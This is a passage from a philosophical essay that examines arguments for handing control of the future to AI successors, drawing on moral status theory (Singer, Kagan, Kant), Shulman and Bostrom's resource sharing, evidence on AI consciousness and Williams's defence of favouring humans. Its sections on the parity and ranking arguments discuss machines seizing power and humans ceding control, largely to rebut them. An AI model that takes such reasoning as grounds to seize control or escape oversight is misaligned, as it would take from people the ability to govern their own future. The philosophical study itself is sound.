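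Taylor also rejects the claim that humans are morally superior to other species. He argues that only moral agents can be morally better or worse than each other. A person who keeps promises may be morally better than one who breaks them, but calling a human morally better than a cheetah misunderstands what "morally better" means, because a cheetah is not a moral agent.

This argument works well against boasting about talents but less well for values, because some human values are not especially suited to human needs. The standard that no animal should suffer needlessly, for example, would help pigs at least as much as people, and a pig able to understand it might well agree with it. Taylor could reply that humans seldom live by this standard, given how many animals they slaughter. That is a fair criticism of human behavior, but it assumes the standard is good. Taylor needs such a standard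 himself, since he thinks that any moral agent, of whatever species, should respect all living things.

His argument also can't show that species are equal. If there is no fair scale for comparing humans with cheetahs, there is no fair way to judge them equal either.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill holds that if all or almost all people who have tried two pleasures prefer one of them, that one is better. Korsgaard explains in *On the Value of People and Animals* that earlier utilitarians had measured pleasure by its intensity and duration, and that Mill added quality. Educated people prefer poetry to cruder amusements, regardless of which gives the greater quantity of pleasure, and Mill took this to show that poetry gives a higher quality of pleasure.

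Mill also applied the test across species. He argued that few people would agree to become an animal in return for a lifetime of an animal's pleasures, and concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. He wrote that if the pig disagrees, it is because it knows only its own side of the question.

But humans don't know the pig's side either. They know what it is like to eat and lie in the sun, but not what these are like for a pig, with its sense of smell and perhaps no thought of next year. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar point about bats in 1974. If you imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, you learn what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. People who refuse to become pigs are mostly refusing to lose what they already care about. A pig that understood the offer might refuse to become human for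 the same reason.

Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for defending animals, suggests a way to compare the lives of different species in *Practical Ethics*. He imagines living as a horse, then as a human, and then entering a third state in which he remembers exactly what both lives were like and can choose between them. But he would need some preferences in order to choose, and it is hard to say which preferences would be fair to both lives. Anyone who can compare two lives and weigh reasons is already more like the human than the horse.

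Mill's test is hard to apply even to humans, because some people know the higher pleasures and still choose the lower ones. Mill says they have lost their capacity for the higher ones, which comes close to disqualifying any judge who gives the wrong answer. The test also compares pleasures, whereas Darwin's bees act from duty. To compare their values with ours, we would need someone who had sincerely believed in killing brothers and, at another time, in sparing them. People have changed their minds about slavery and duelling, so we can sometimes run a test like this within our own species, but nobody has run one between species.

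### Moral realism and the Darwinian dilemma

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, much as 91 would not be a prime number even if everyone believed it was. If realists are right, bees who think it is their duty to kill their brothers may be mistaken.

One argument for realism starts from values that seem mistaken in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He is not mistaken about the facts and his preferences may be consistent, yet he seems to be making a mistake.

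David Enoch offers another argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). If one friend wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, they should compromise, because neither preference should take priority. But if one friend wants to torture a cat and the other objects, the objector shouldn't compromise by agreeing to a shorter period of torture. Enoch thinks this difference would be hard to explain if moral views were only preferences.

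Realists needn't side with humans on everything. They can accept that circumstances affect what is right, so that killing a brother might be permissible if the whole hive would otherwise starve. A realist who believes that animal suffering is very bad will also probably conclude that most people have bad values about farming.

The philosopher Sharon Street raised a famous problem for realists in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. For example, nearly everyone believes they should look after their own children, and ancestors inclined to do so would have left more descendants. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

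If selection shaped people's values without any relation to moral truth, those values would be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks it is a poor one, because moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. People who feel that they should care for their children do care for them, and this spreads their genes whether or not the feeling is correct. So realists must either accept the coincidence or defend a poor scientific hypothesis.

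Enoch accepts that selection didn't track moral truths, but he thinks our values could match them for another reason. Selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce. If survival is usually good, creatures that evolved by selection will tend to value things that really are good. But this explanation relies on the belief that survival is good, which is the sort of belief evolution would have given us whether or not it was true. Enoch can reply that people also have to trust their eyes when they check their eyesight. But they can compare what they see with what they touch and with what instruments detect, and it's not clear what the equivalent would be for values.

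Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept that evolution explains why people favour their families, and they think this counts against favouring them. But it's much harder to see how evolution could have produced the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, so they think this belief comes from reason. If they are right, a wise bee and a wise human would both arrive at it, roughly as Sidgwick expected. Street answers that people can only assess a value by relying on other values, which evolution has also influenced.

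Street concludes that there are no values for creatures to discover apart from the ones they hold. A creature's reasons depend on what follows from its own values, given the facts, so it can be wrong about what it has reason to do if it misjudges what those values imply. But two species could both reason perfectly and still reach opposite conclusions about killing brothers. Sebo isn't sure about Korsgaard's argument because a creature might value many things without being committed to valuing anyone else, and he cites a later essay by Street, *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, on this point.

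### The pebble-sorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, describes a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, but an attentive reader will notice that correct heaps always contain a prime number of pebbles. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his people took centuries to see that it wasn't. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

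Yudkowsky's story of the pebble-sorters makes fun of people who think that a sufficiently clever machine is bound to share their values. The pebble-sorters are about to build AI, and most of them aren't worried about how it will sort, because greater intelligence has always gone with better heaps. Their nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of only two or three, and sometimes stupid ones of nine. The pebble-sorters assume that even an AI instructed to make heaps of 91 would soon see its mistake and reprogram itself.

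He also uses the pebble-sorters to illustrate a theory of what moral words mean. When humans call something "better", he thinks, they are referring to particular things they care about, such as happiness, fairness and freedom from pain, and not to whatever the speaker's species happens to care about. The pebble-sorters have a word that plays the same role in their lives, but it refers to prime heaps. On this theory, humans really are better than pebble-sorters. The pebble-sorters rank higher by their own standard, but that standard is about prime heaps rather than what is better, and humans have no reason to care about it.

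If Yudkowsky is right, a drug that made everyone enjoy cruelty would make people stop caring about what is right, but it would not make cruelty right. People can also be wrong about their own values, as Biko was about 91, so the theory leaves room for moral progress.

The theory can sound like chauvinism, since a pebble-sorter could make the same argument for its own values. Yudkowsky accepts that it could, but doesn't think this matters. People who rescue a drowning child do it for the child's sake, not because rescuing children is a human custom.

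A more serious objection comes from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who in the early 1990s imagined a twin of Earth where people use moral words for a somewhat different set of things. Most of us would think that the two peoples disagree about what is right. If Yudkowsky's theory is true, they are only talking about different subjects, like an American and an Englishman discussing football. Yudkowsky can reply that they still conflict, because each wants to do something that the other wants to stop. But people who call the pebble-sorters wrong usually mean more than that the pebble-sorters' goals conflict with their own. Humans also disagree with each other, and the theory gives them a shared standard only if most of their disagreements would disappear on reflection.

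### Six verdicts on infanticide

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs. A lioness who loses her cubs is soon ready to mate again, so the killers can father more cubs of their own. Hardly anyone would blame an ordinary lion for this, although a realist might still say the cubs' deaths are bad.

Street's 2006 paper suggests a harder case by asking what people would value if they had evolved more like lions. A male might feel that the situation called for killing another male's young, and the mother might not hold it against him. Suppose these creatures could also reason about ethics as well as we can, and still approved of the killing.

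| View | Are the reasoning lions wrong to approve? | Are values that condemn the killing better? |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard: tethered value | Yes. A lion that treats its own life as worth protecting has to treat a cub's life the same way. | Yes, but humans who hold them are not superior to lions and do not matter more. |
| Taylor: human standards | His argument about superiority does not settle it, although he thinks any moral agent should respect the cubs. | Only if the standard is one that any moral agent should accept, and not just one that suits human families. |
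| Mill: competent judges | Nobody can say, because nobody has lived both as a lion and as a human. | Nobody can say. |
| Moral realism | Yes, if it is wrong to kill infants for gain whatever anyone thinks. | Yes, because they are closer to the truth. |
| Street: the Darwinian dilemma | Not necessarily. They are wrong only if the killing conflicts with other things they value. | By human standards they are, but there is no neutral standard. |
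| Yudkowsky: the pebble-sorters | Yes, and no amount of approval among lions would change that. | Yes, in the ordinary human sense of "better". |

Mill's test of competent judges doesn't help him condemn the killing, but he could still condemn it as a utilitarian, because he opposed suffering whoever caused it.

The last column is about values that condemn infanticide, because not all humans have held them. As Darwin told Sidgwick, people have killed infants too, and some of them thought it was perfectly acceptable. So even those who say that the lions have worse values are ranking two opinions about infanticide rather than two species, since members of either species might hold either opinion.

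### How the parity argument undercuts itself

Street comes closest to accepting the parity argument's first premise, that no species has better values than any other, because she thinks there is no neutral standard for ranking values. But if she is right, people have reason to act on their own values without first proving them superior, and most people value having a say in their own future. Her view therefore gives us a reason to reject the second premise, that humans need better values to have grounds for keeping control.

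If no values are better than any others, then wanting to keep control is no worse than wanting to take it. A woman who can't prove that she deserves her house more than a stranger does still has no reason to give it to him. Similarly, if human values are no better than those of machines, that alone gives humans no reason to hand over control.

Someone might object that it is unfair to hold on to power without a justification, but this appeals to fairness, a value that not every creature cares about. If humans ought to be fair whether or not they care about fairness, then at least one value is better than its rivals, and the first premise is false. If fairness is no better than any other value, humans can ignore the objection.

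The parity argument is stronger when its defender appeals to consistency. Humans object when one group of people rules another without justification, so by their own standards they owe machines a justification too. This is a legitimate argument, but it starts from human values, and fairness is only one of those. People also care about their children's safety and about living under governments they can remove. Even if fairness outweighed everything else, it would seem to favour a compromise, as it does when Enoch's friends disagree about whether to play tennis or see a film. It's hard to see how fairness could require giving everything to the machines.

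If the first premise is true, humans can't object to a machine seizing power on the grounds that its values are worse than theirs. They could still resist, and their reason to resist would be as strong as the machine's reason to seize power.

### Could a machine's values be better than ours?

If moral realism is true, a machine's values could be objectively better than ours, because the machine could be right where we are wrong. But even if a superintelligent machine found moral truths the way it finds mathematical ones, as realists sometimes expect, it could know what is right without caring about it. An AI built to make heaps of 91 pebbles, for example, might understand exactly why the pebble-sorters think such heaps are a mistake and still keep making them.

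Street's dilemma also applies to machines. Developers shape a machine's values by rewarding behaviour they like or can measure, and realists would have to explain why this should lead to moral truths any more reliably than natural selection did. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the technical problem of giving AI the right values from the normative problem of deciding which values those are. If evolution has distorted human values, copying them into machines won't solve the normative problem. Machines that learn from human writing could pick up the same distortions.

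Korsgaard could also accept that a machine had better values than ours, as long as it could reflect on its reasons. It might treat other animals as she thinks everyone should, which few humans do. But better values wouldn't make the machine more important than a human. For that, its good would have to matter more even from the human's point of view, and it might not have a good of the relevant kind at all. Regular maintenance is good for a car, but nothing matters to the car, and the same could be true of a very intelligent machine. Taylor's point about cheetahs applies to machines too. A machine that considered itself superior because it could calculate faster would be judging humans by a standard that suits machines.

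A machine that could experience both something like a human life and a very different life of its own would be better placed than anyone alive today to compare the two, as Mill's test requires. But nobody knows whether machines can experience anything, and this one would also need preferences of its own to choose between the two lives, as Singer would in his third state.

If Street or Yudkowsky is right, we could call a machine's values better than ours only by standards we already have or would reach on reflection. A machine could still do very well by those standards. It might be more patient than people are and less inclined to favour whoever is nearby. It might also notice that two of our values conflict, or that one of them has consequences we have missed, as the philosopher with the heaps of 103 and 19 did for the pebble-sorters. If a machine cared about something completely different,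 Street would find no neutral scale on which it ranked above us, and Yudkowsky would call its values worse, however intelligent it was.

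## Does greater ability give a being greater moral worth?

How much someone matters doesn't usually depend on how good their values are. A surgeon gives a thief with a broken leg the same anaesthetic as anyone else. So a machine with worse values than ours could still matter more than we do, and one with excellent values might not matter at all. People who rank humans above other animals often point to human intelligence. If intelligence is what makes a being matter, a sufficiently intelligent machine would matter more than any human.

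In 1789, Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, rejected the idea that greater ability gives a creature greater moral worth. He observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational and communicates better than a month-old baby. He thought a creature has moral standing because it can suffer, whether or not it can reason or talk.

### Equal interests and unequal lives

Peter Singer built on Bentham in *Animal Liberation* (1975). For Singer, a being has interests only if things can be good or bad for it. A stone has no interests because kicking it along the road does it no harm, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Under his principle of equal consideration of interests, similar interests count equally, whoever has them.

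Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* considers a choice between hurting a monkey and hurting a human. Both would feel the same amount of pain, neither would dread it beforehand or remember it afterwards, and it would have no other consequences. On Singer's view, the monkey's species is no reason to hurt it instead of the human. Intelligence makes no difference either, just as most people don't think a professor's toothache matters more than a plumber's.

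Outside such artificial cases, a more intelligent creature often has more at stake. A person, unlike a dog, might dread an operation for weeks. But intelligence can also reduce suffering. Singer points out that captors can tell a prisoner of war that he will go free when the fighting ends, while nobody can explain to a trapped wild animal that its captors mean no harm.

Similarly, Singer thinks it is normally worse to kill a person who has plans and close relationships than to kill a mouse, because the person loses more. Someone who saves a child before a few chickens can therefore be treating everyone's interests equally. The philosopher David DeGrazia has tentatively defended a view of this kind, called the Interests Model. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that, under this model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, and a rescuer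 should normally save a human before a dog only because the human has more or stronger interests. "Status" here means moral worth in the narrow sense of how much an interest counts because of who has it, apart from how strong the interest is.

On this view, an intelligent machine's pain would count no more than an equal human pain. But if the machine could look forward to ten thousand enjoyable years, it would lose more by dying than a human would, and a rescuer might have to save it first.

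### Kagan's case for hierarchy

The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, outlines the opposing view, which he defends at length in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He calls Singer's position unitarianism, because it gives everyone with moral standing the same status. Kagan thinks that people have a higher status than animals, and that some animals have a higher status than others. His main argument has two premises:

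1. The features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, so some beings have more of them, or have them in a more developed form.
2. Unless something prevents it, beings with more of these features count for more.

Suppose a person has a moral status of 1 and a rabbit 0.2 (these figures are illustrative, not Kagan's). If both feel a pain of strength 10, the person's pain counts as 10 and the rabbit's as 2 on Kagan's view, while both count as 10 on Singer's.

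A unitarian can ask why a feature that has nothing to do with pain should change how much a pain matters. A person's ability to write poetry, which a rabbit lacks, doesn't make a burn hurt more. Kagan's answer relies partly on unitarianism's consequences. There are billions of mice with short, hard lives, and if their suffering counts as much as ours, we might owe them an enormous amount of help. *How to Count Animals* treats this as a sign that unitarianism asks too much. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on the book, rejects both this objection and Kagan's claim that moral standing ultimately rests on agency, roughly the capacity to have aims and act on them.

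The disagreement about agency seems more important. A duty can be very demanding and still be a duty, as caring for a newborn is. But if standing rests on the capacity to suffer, and a rabbit can suffer as badly as a person, then Kagan's first premise gives no reason to discount the rabbit's pain. His hierarchy depends on features that people have to a greater degree than rabbits, and agency is a natural candidate.

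Kagan worries that readers will think he is excusing the way people treat animals, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He thinks animals count for less than people, but for far more than people ordinarily recognise. This matters for successionists who want to use his hierarchy, because if he is right, machines that ranked above us would still owe us a great deal.

### Severe cognitive disability

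Some humans have cognitive disabilities so severe that a pig or a dog surpasses them in the abilities that supposedly give people a higher status. Few people think these humans' suffering therefore matters less. According to Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), most people are sure that someone with a severe cognitive disability is as inviolable as anyone else, and philosophers in the debate about animals took this conviction as given to show that common beliefs about animals are inconsistent with it. McMahan notes that another philosopher, Eva Kittay, questions what it means to suppose that some humans lack the relevant capacities at all.

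Kagan's view gives a lower status to humans who fall short of being persons, which he admits most people will find hard to accept. One of two ways he softens it is through an idea he calls modal personhood. A severely disabled human could have been a person, and Kagan thinks this gives them a higher status than an animal with the same mental abilities.

It's not obvious why an ability that someone never had should affect how much their pain matters now. The idea may also apply too widely. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin, starts discussing its plans for next summer and writes poetry, and he would give that dog the same status as a human. If such a vitamin existed, every ordinary retriever could have been a person. Kagan can reply that modal personhood comes in degrees, and that the possibility is more remote for a dog. But it might not be remote at all for software,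 since a simple program could have been much cleverer if its developers had trained it for longer.

Kagan also softens the view through what he calls practical realism, which takes into account the limits of the people who have to apply moral rules. People are bad at judging exactly how developed another mind is, so rules with dozens of levels of status would lead to constant mistakes. He expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels, and he tentatively puts great apes, dolphins, whales and squid just below persons, and insects and spiders at the bottom. People might also be incapable of treating disabled humans as no better than animals, in which case the best rules might give all but the most severely disabled humans the same status as everyone else.

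Practical realism also helps Kagan deal with ordinary differences between people. If greater mental abilities bring greater status, a brilliant physicist should count for slightly more than her neighbour. Kagan is fairly comfortable with this, because the difference is trivial compared with the one between a person and a fly, but he knows many readers won't be. Rules with only a few levels of status would almost certainly put all normal adults on the same level.

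This makes human equality depend on how poorly we can tell minds apart and how hard we find it to treat others harshly. Kagan allows that better judges could use more levels of moral status, though he doubts that humans could use enough to place normal adults on different levels. A machine that measured minds accurately and found it easy to act on the results might be able to. His reason for treating people as equals would therefore be weaker if such machines made the rules.

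### Equal dignity above a threshold

Many philosophers and religious believers think that all persons have the same moral worth, however able they are. In 1785, Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price from beings that have dignity. Something else of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but not a person. Kant thought people have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral reasons, and in his view being better at reasoning doesn't give someone more dignity.

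In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that people can have more or less of the capacity for moral judgement, but everyone who has enough of it is owed equal justice. He compares this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the centre.

Christians often base equal dignity on the belief that God made humans in his own image. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on AI, states that a person's worth does not depend on skills, achievements or success, and that people keep their dignity even when they can't use their abilities. Pope Leo XIV has since written an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*,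 on capital and labour. In that letter, Leo XIII condemned employers who valued workers solely for their physical powers. Someone who believes in equal dignity could object in the same way to valuing people solely for their intelligence.

The Kantian and Christian views have different consequences for disabled humans and for machines. If dignity depends on the capacity for moral reasoning, a human who never develops it seems to have no dignity, and Kantians have to find some other reason to include them. *Antiqua et Nova* avoids this problem because it does not make dignity depend on abilities. A machine that could reason morally would qualify for dignity on the Kantian view. That ability would not be enough if dignity comes from being human, and neither view ranks the machine above humans.

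An obvious objection to thresholds is that they seem to treat similar differences in ability very differently. If a being would lose its equal status by losing enough of its capacity for reason, why should gaining the same amount make no difference? Humans have also placed the highest threshold just below themselves, which is suspicious.

Some abilities do matter only up to a threshold, though. A person who doesn't understand what an operation involves can't consent to it. Once they understand well enough, the decision is theirs, and a patient who is a professor of surgery has no greater right to refuse. Equal status could work the same way if it comes from being able to make and answer for one's own choices. The suspicion of bias is fair, but it doesn't show that the threshold is in the wrong place. Most people would also apply the threshold to visitors from another planet who could reason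 with us.

### Could anything rank above a person?

Philosophers have discussed this question mainly by imagining humans with drastically enhanced minds. Allen Buchanan, in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that enhancements such as better memories or stronger bodies could raise anyone above the status of a person. He treats personhood as a threshold and thinks everyone who meets it has the same status.

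Nicholas Agar disagrees in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. He argues that if moral status depends on cognitive abilities, beings without the abilities needed for a given status can't adequately describe them. A mouse has no idea what makes someone a person. Humans would likewise be unable to adequately describe the abilities that would put a being above persons, so our failure to think of a higher status is no evidence that there isn't one. Agar also argues by induction that, since people already sacrifice rocks before animals and animals before persons, there is no reason to assume that the series ends with us.

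The induction is weak because the series is so short and humans ranked its members themselves. Agar's point about description also makes his argument hard to use on behalf of machines. If humans can't understand what would put a being above persons, they can't check whether a particular machine has it. A machine might say that it does, but an ordinary machine that is good at persuasion could say the same.

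DeGrazia gives a different argument for a higher status. He argues that those who accept a threshold between sentient animals and persons should be open to another between persons and vastly superior "post-persons". That is reasonable, but someone would have to explain what the higher threshold is. Persons, unlike animals, can give and ask for reasons, which changes how others can treat them. For example, people can make agreements, or object to a decision and hear a justification. Doing all this a million times faster would be useful, but it's hard to see how it would create a new kind of moral relationship.

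McMahan's title pairs cognitive disability with cognitive enhancement, two closely connected problems. Anyone who says that a disabled human has lower moral status because they lack certain abilities will find it hard to deny that a being with far greater abilities could have higher status. Kagan says that anyone who accepts a hierarchy of moral status must be open to "superior beings", a prospect he finds humbling but acceptable.

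Agar believes that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible, but he concludes that people shouldn't create them because ordinary persons would probably suffer as a result. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but thinks the harm to ordinary persons might be compensated or outweighed.

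### Which views support the ranking argument?

According to the ranking argument, humans rank above chimpanzees because they have more of some quality, machines will have even more of it, and whoever has the most should have control. Suppose ranking higher means having greater moral worth.

If Singer is right, humans don't have a higher moral status than chimpanzees, so machines can't inherit one by surpassing our abilities. Machines might have more to lose than we do, but that depends on how good their lives are, and a brilliant machine that enjoyed nothing would have very little to lose.

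If there is a threshold, humans may well rank above chimpanzees, because humans are persons and chimpanzees aren't. But the ranking argument then fails, because it needs a quality that comes in degrees. Unlike intelligence, being a person doesn't, at least once someone is clearly past the threshold. A machine that passed it would be our equal, however much it learned afterwards.

The successionist's argument is much stronger if Kagan is right that moral status rises with mental abilities and might rise past ours. Even then, Kagan expects only a few levels of status, so a machine would need to be vastly more developed than a human to reach a new one. The successionist would also have to accept lower status for some disabled humans, or explain why differences in ability matter between humans and machines but not among humans. They would still need to show that higher status gives a right to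 rule, which Kagan did not intend his hierarchy of animals to establish.

### Dividing 100 units between humans and machines

Machines could have very strong moral claims without having a higher moral status than humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish super-patients, which have a higher moral status than humans, from super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They focus on super-beneficiaries because the possibility of super-patients is more controversial.

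They describe several ways a machine mind could become a super-beneficiary. It might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. It might also enjoy more intense pleasures. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal adds nearly as many, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could make the pleasures as strong as the pains.

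The simplest possibility is that machine minds will need little energy to run. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life.

Now suppose that ten humans and 990 machines have to divide a fixed store of 100 units of energy. One unit provides either one month of human life or 120 months of machine life. To keep things simple, assume that the machines are conscious, that a month of life is equally good for either kind of being, and that later months are as good as earlier ones. If humans get *h* units, the total number of months is:

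*h* + 120(100 − *h*) = 12,000 − 119*h*

Every unit that goes to a human therefore reduces the total by 119 months.

| Rule | Units for humans | Units for machines | Months of human life | Months of machine life | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 0 | 100 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Equal shares for the two groups | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6,000 | 6,050 |
| Equal shares for each individual | 1 | 99 | 1 | 11,880 | 11,881 |
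| Guarantee each human one unit, then give the rest to machines | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10,800 | 10,810 |

Someone who maximises total good gives the humans nothing, even though no human counts for less than a machine. Even if humans had a higher moral status, so that each month of human life counted a hundred times as much as a month of machine life, a unit of resources would still do more good if it went to the machines, by 120 to 100. Unitarians who are also utilitarians therefore have more reason to worry about machines that need few resources than about superior ones.

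People who believe in equal dignity don't have to maximise anything, but equal shares can go badly for humans too. If every individual gets the same share, each receives a tenth of a unit, which keeps a human alive for three days and a machine for a year. If the machines copied themselves, the human shares would shrink further. Splitting resources equally between the two groups would prevent this, but each human would then get about 99 times as much as each machine, which is hard to defend if they are all equals.

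A guaranteed minimum does much better. Each human gets a month, each machine gets almost eleven, and the total is only about 10% below the maximum. Shulman and Bostrom favour such a compromise. One of the divisions they consider gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. With only 100 units, the human share would keep each of the ten humans alive for about 43 minutes. Shulman and Bostrom assume machines will make the world astronomically richer. In this example, the store would have to grow a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, before 0.01% of it gave every human a full month.

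To judge whether guaranteeing a human minimum discriminates against machines, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept the same arrangement among humans. They imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Governments would surely limit how many children people could have this way, because otherwise no welfare system could survive. Limits on copying machine minds could be fair for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom add that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

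*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two ways of outweighing a human. One extraordinary machine might have a stronger claim than a human, or many ordinary machines might have a stronger claim together. In the example above, which is of the second kind, a month of any one machine's life is worth no more than a month of a human's, but the machines have the stronger claim because the same energy supports much more machine life. Humans who needed as little energy would have the same claim to resources, so the claim doesn't make any machine a higher kind of being.

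### The evidence on AI consciousness

All of this assumed that the machines are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. For Bentham and Singer, they must also be sentient, or able to have good and bad experiences. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 publications and found that scholars mentioned sentience or consciousness more often than any other requirement, though some preferred autonomy, rationality or other capacities. If standing rests on agency, as Kagan thinks, a machine might have moral standing without experiencing anything. For Singer, such a machine would have no interests, however capable it was.

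An AI system's statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it is conscious. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model could describe feelings convincingly without having any. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in how the systems work. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as a central workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with most of the indicators.

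This method is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and scientists disagree about them. The Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories of consciousness by recording the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted, and some of each theory's predictions failed. Other researchers, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, suspect that consciousness depends on being alive, in which case better software would not produce it.

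In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into models while they were running and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey could check the answers because he knew what he had inserted, which nobody can do when a model claims to be happy. The result suggests that models have some unreliable access to their own internal states, but it doesn't show that they consciously experience those states.

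The most systematic recent assessment of AI consciousness is probably the Digital Consciousness Model, which Derek Shiller, Laura Duffy and colleagues released in January 2026. They combined evidence from many competing views of consciousness and found that it counted against consciousness in language models from 2024, though not decisively, and much more strongly against it in simple chatbots from the 1960s. Shiller is hard to accuse of bias against machines, since he has also argued that humanity should let artificial successors replace it. But AI systems have changed a great deal since 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Anthropic, in guidelines for its models published the same month, describes their moral status as deeply uncertain.

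*Why digital minds could be a big deal* distinguishes AI systems that are moral patients from "digital minds", which have enough evidence of being moral patients to make moral consideration worthwhile. People can therefore have good reason to avoid treating a system cruelly before they know whether it can suffer, as they do with crabs. Shulman and Bostrom also endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This principle would protect a conscious machine from the kind of prejudice Page complained of in Tegmark's account, but it does not help determine whether a machine is conscious.

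Being careful requires giving up much less than handing over everything does, though a strict maximiser might treat the two the same. In the example with 100 units, suppose there is only a 1% chance that the machines are conscious. A unit given to them then provides an expected 1.2 months of experienced life, compared with one month for a human. The maximiser would therefore still give them the whole store, despite a 99% chance that the ten humans would die to power machines that feel nothing.

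## May humans favour humans because they are human?

Most people would keep the ten humans in that example alive, and many would do so even if they were certain the machines were conscious. Some would give no reason except that the ten are human. Singer would call this speciesism, but it may still be a good reason. If it is, premise 2 of the parity argument is false, because people could refuse to hand over control without claiming their values are better than a machine's. They could also reject premise 4 of the ranking argument, since siding with your own kind doesn't depend on who ranks highest.

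### Williams's "The Human Prejudice"

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He begins with the old belief that humans are important to the universe. Renaissance humanists thought humans were important because they were splendid. Luther thought they were wretched, but that their wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Williams suspects that even Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote gloomily about the tiny earth and the pitiless universe, kept a version of this belief. Russell wrote as if humans had failed a test of cosmic importance, when there is no such test.

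Humans matter more than dogs to people who would rescue a human first. If there is no cosmic point of view, these people needn't believe that humans also matter more to the universe. Korsgaard, who thinks all value is tethered, meaning that whatever matters must matter to someone, could agree with this much.

A racist might likewise say that he favours white people because they are white. Williams replies that racists have seldom offered "because he's white" as a reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's minds and morals. But when we hear that there are humans in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice, just a very deep one.

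Williams also doubts that anyone has a better reason to offer. If we say that humans come first because they have language and culture, we have to explain why culture is better than the amazing variety of insects, and he thinks we could only say that culture matters more to us. He thinks philosophers who appeal to self-awareness or rationality face the same problem.

The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* contain a good reply to Williams. Critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view any more than he does, because someone who denies that humans are more important is also judging from a human point of view. Both sides are then arguing about which human values to act on, and loyalty to humans is only one of those values.

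Williams ends with a science fiction story in which kind and reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans, whom Williams calls collaborators, would agree on principle, while others would resist in the name of humanity.

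Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who had accepted the earlier plan might be reluctant to accept this one, but couldn't rule out that the reluctance was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

He argues that the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea people already have. People rarely need to spell it out because no other animal can appeal to the same idea against them. He doesn't claim that wise aliens would want to remove us, or that impartial people would have to agree with them if they did.

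Successionists resemble Williams's collaborators, and some would happily accept the comparison. But the aliens arrive without our help, whereas people would have to build the machines, so anyone who wants to resist being replaced can start by asking people not to build them.

### Singer and Savulescu's replies

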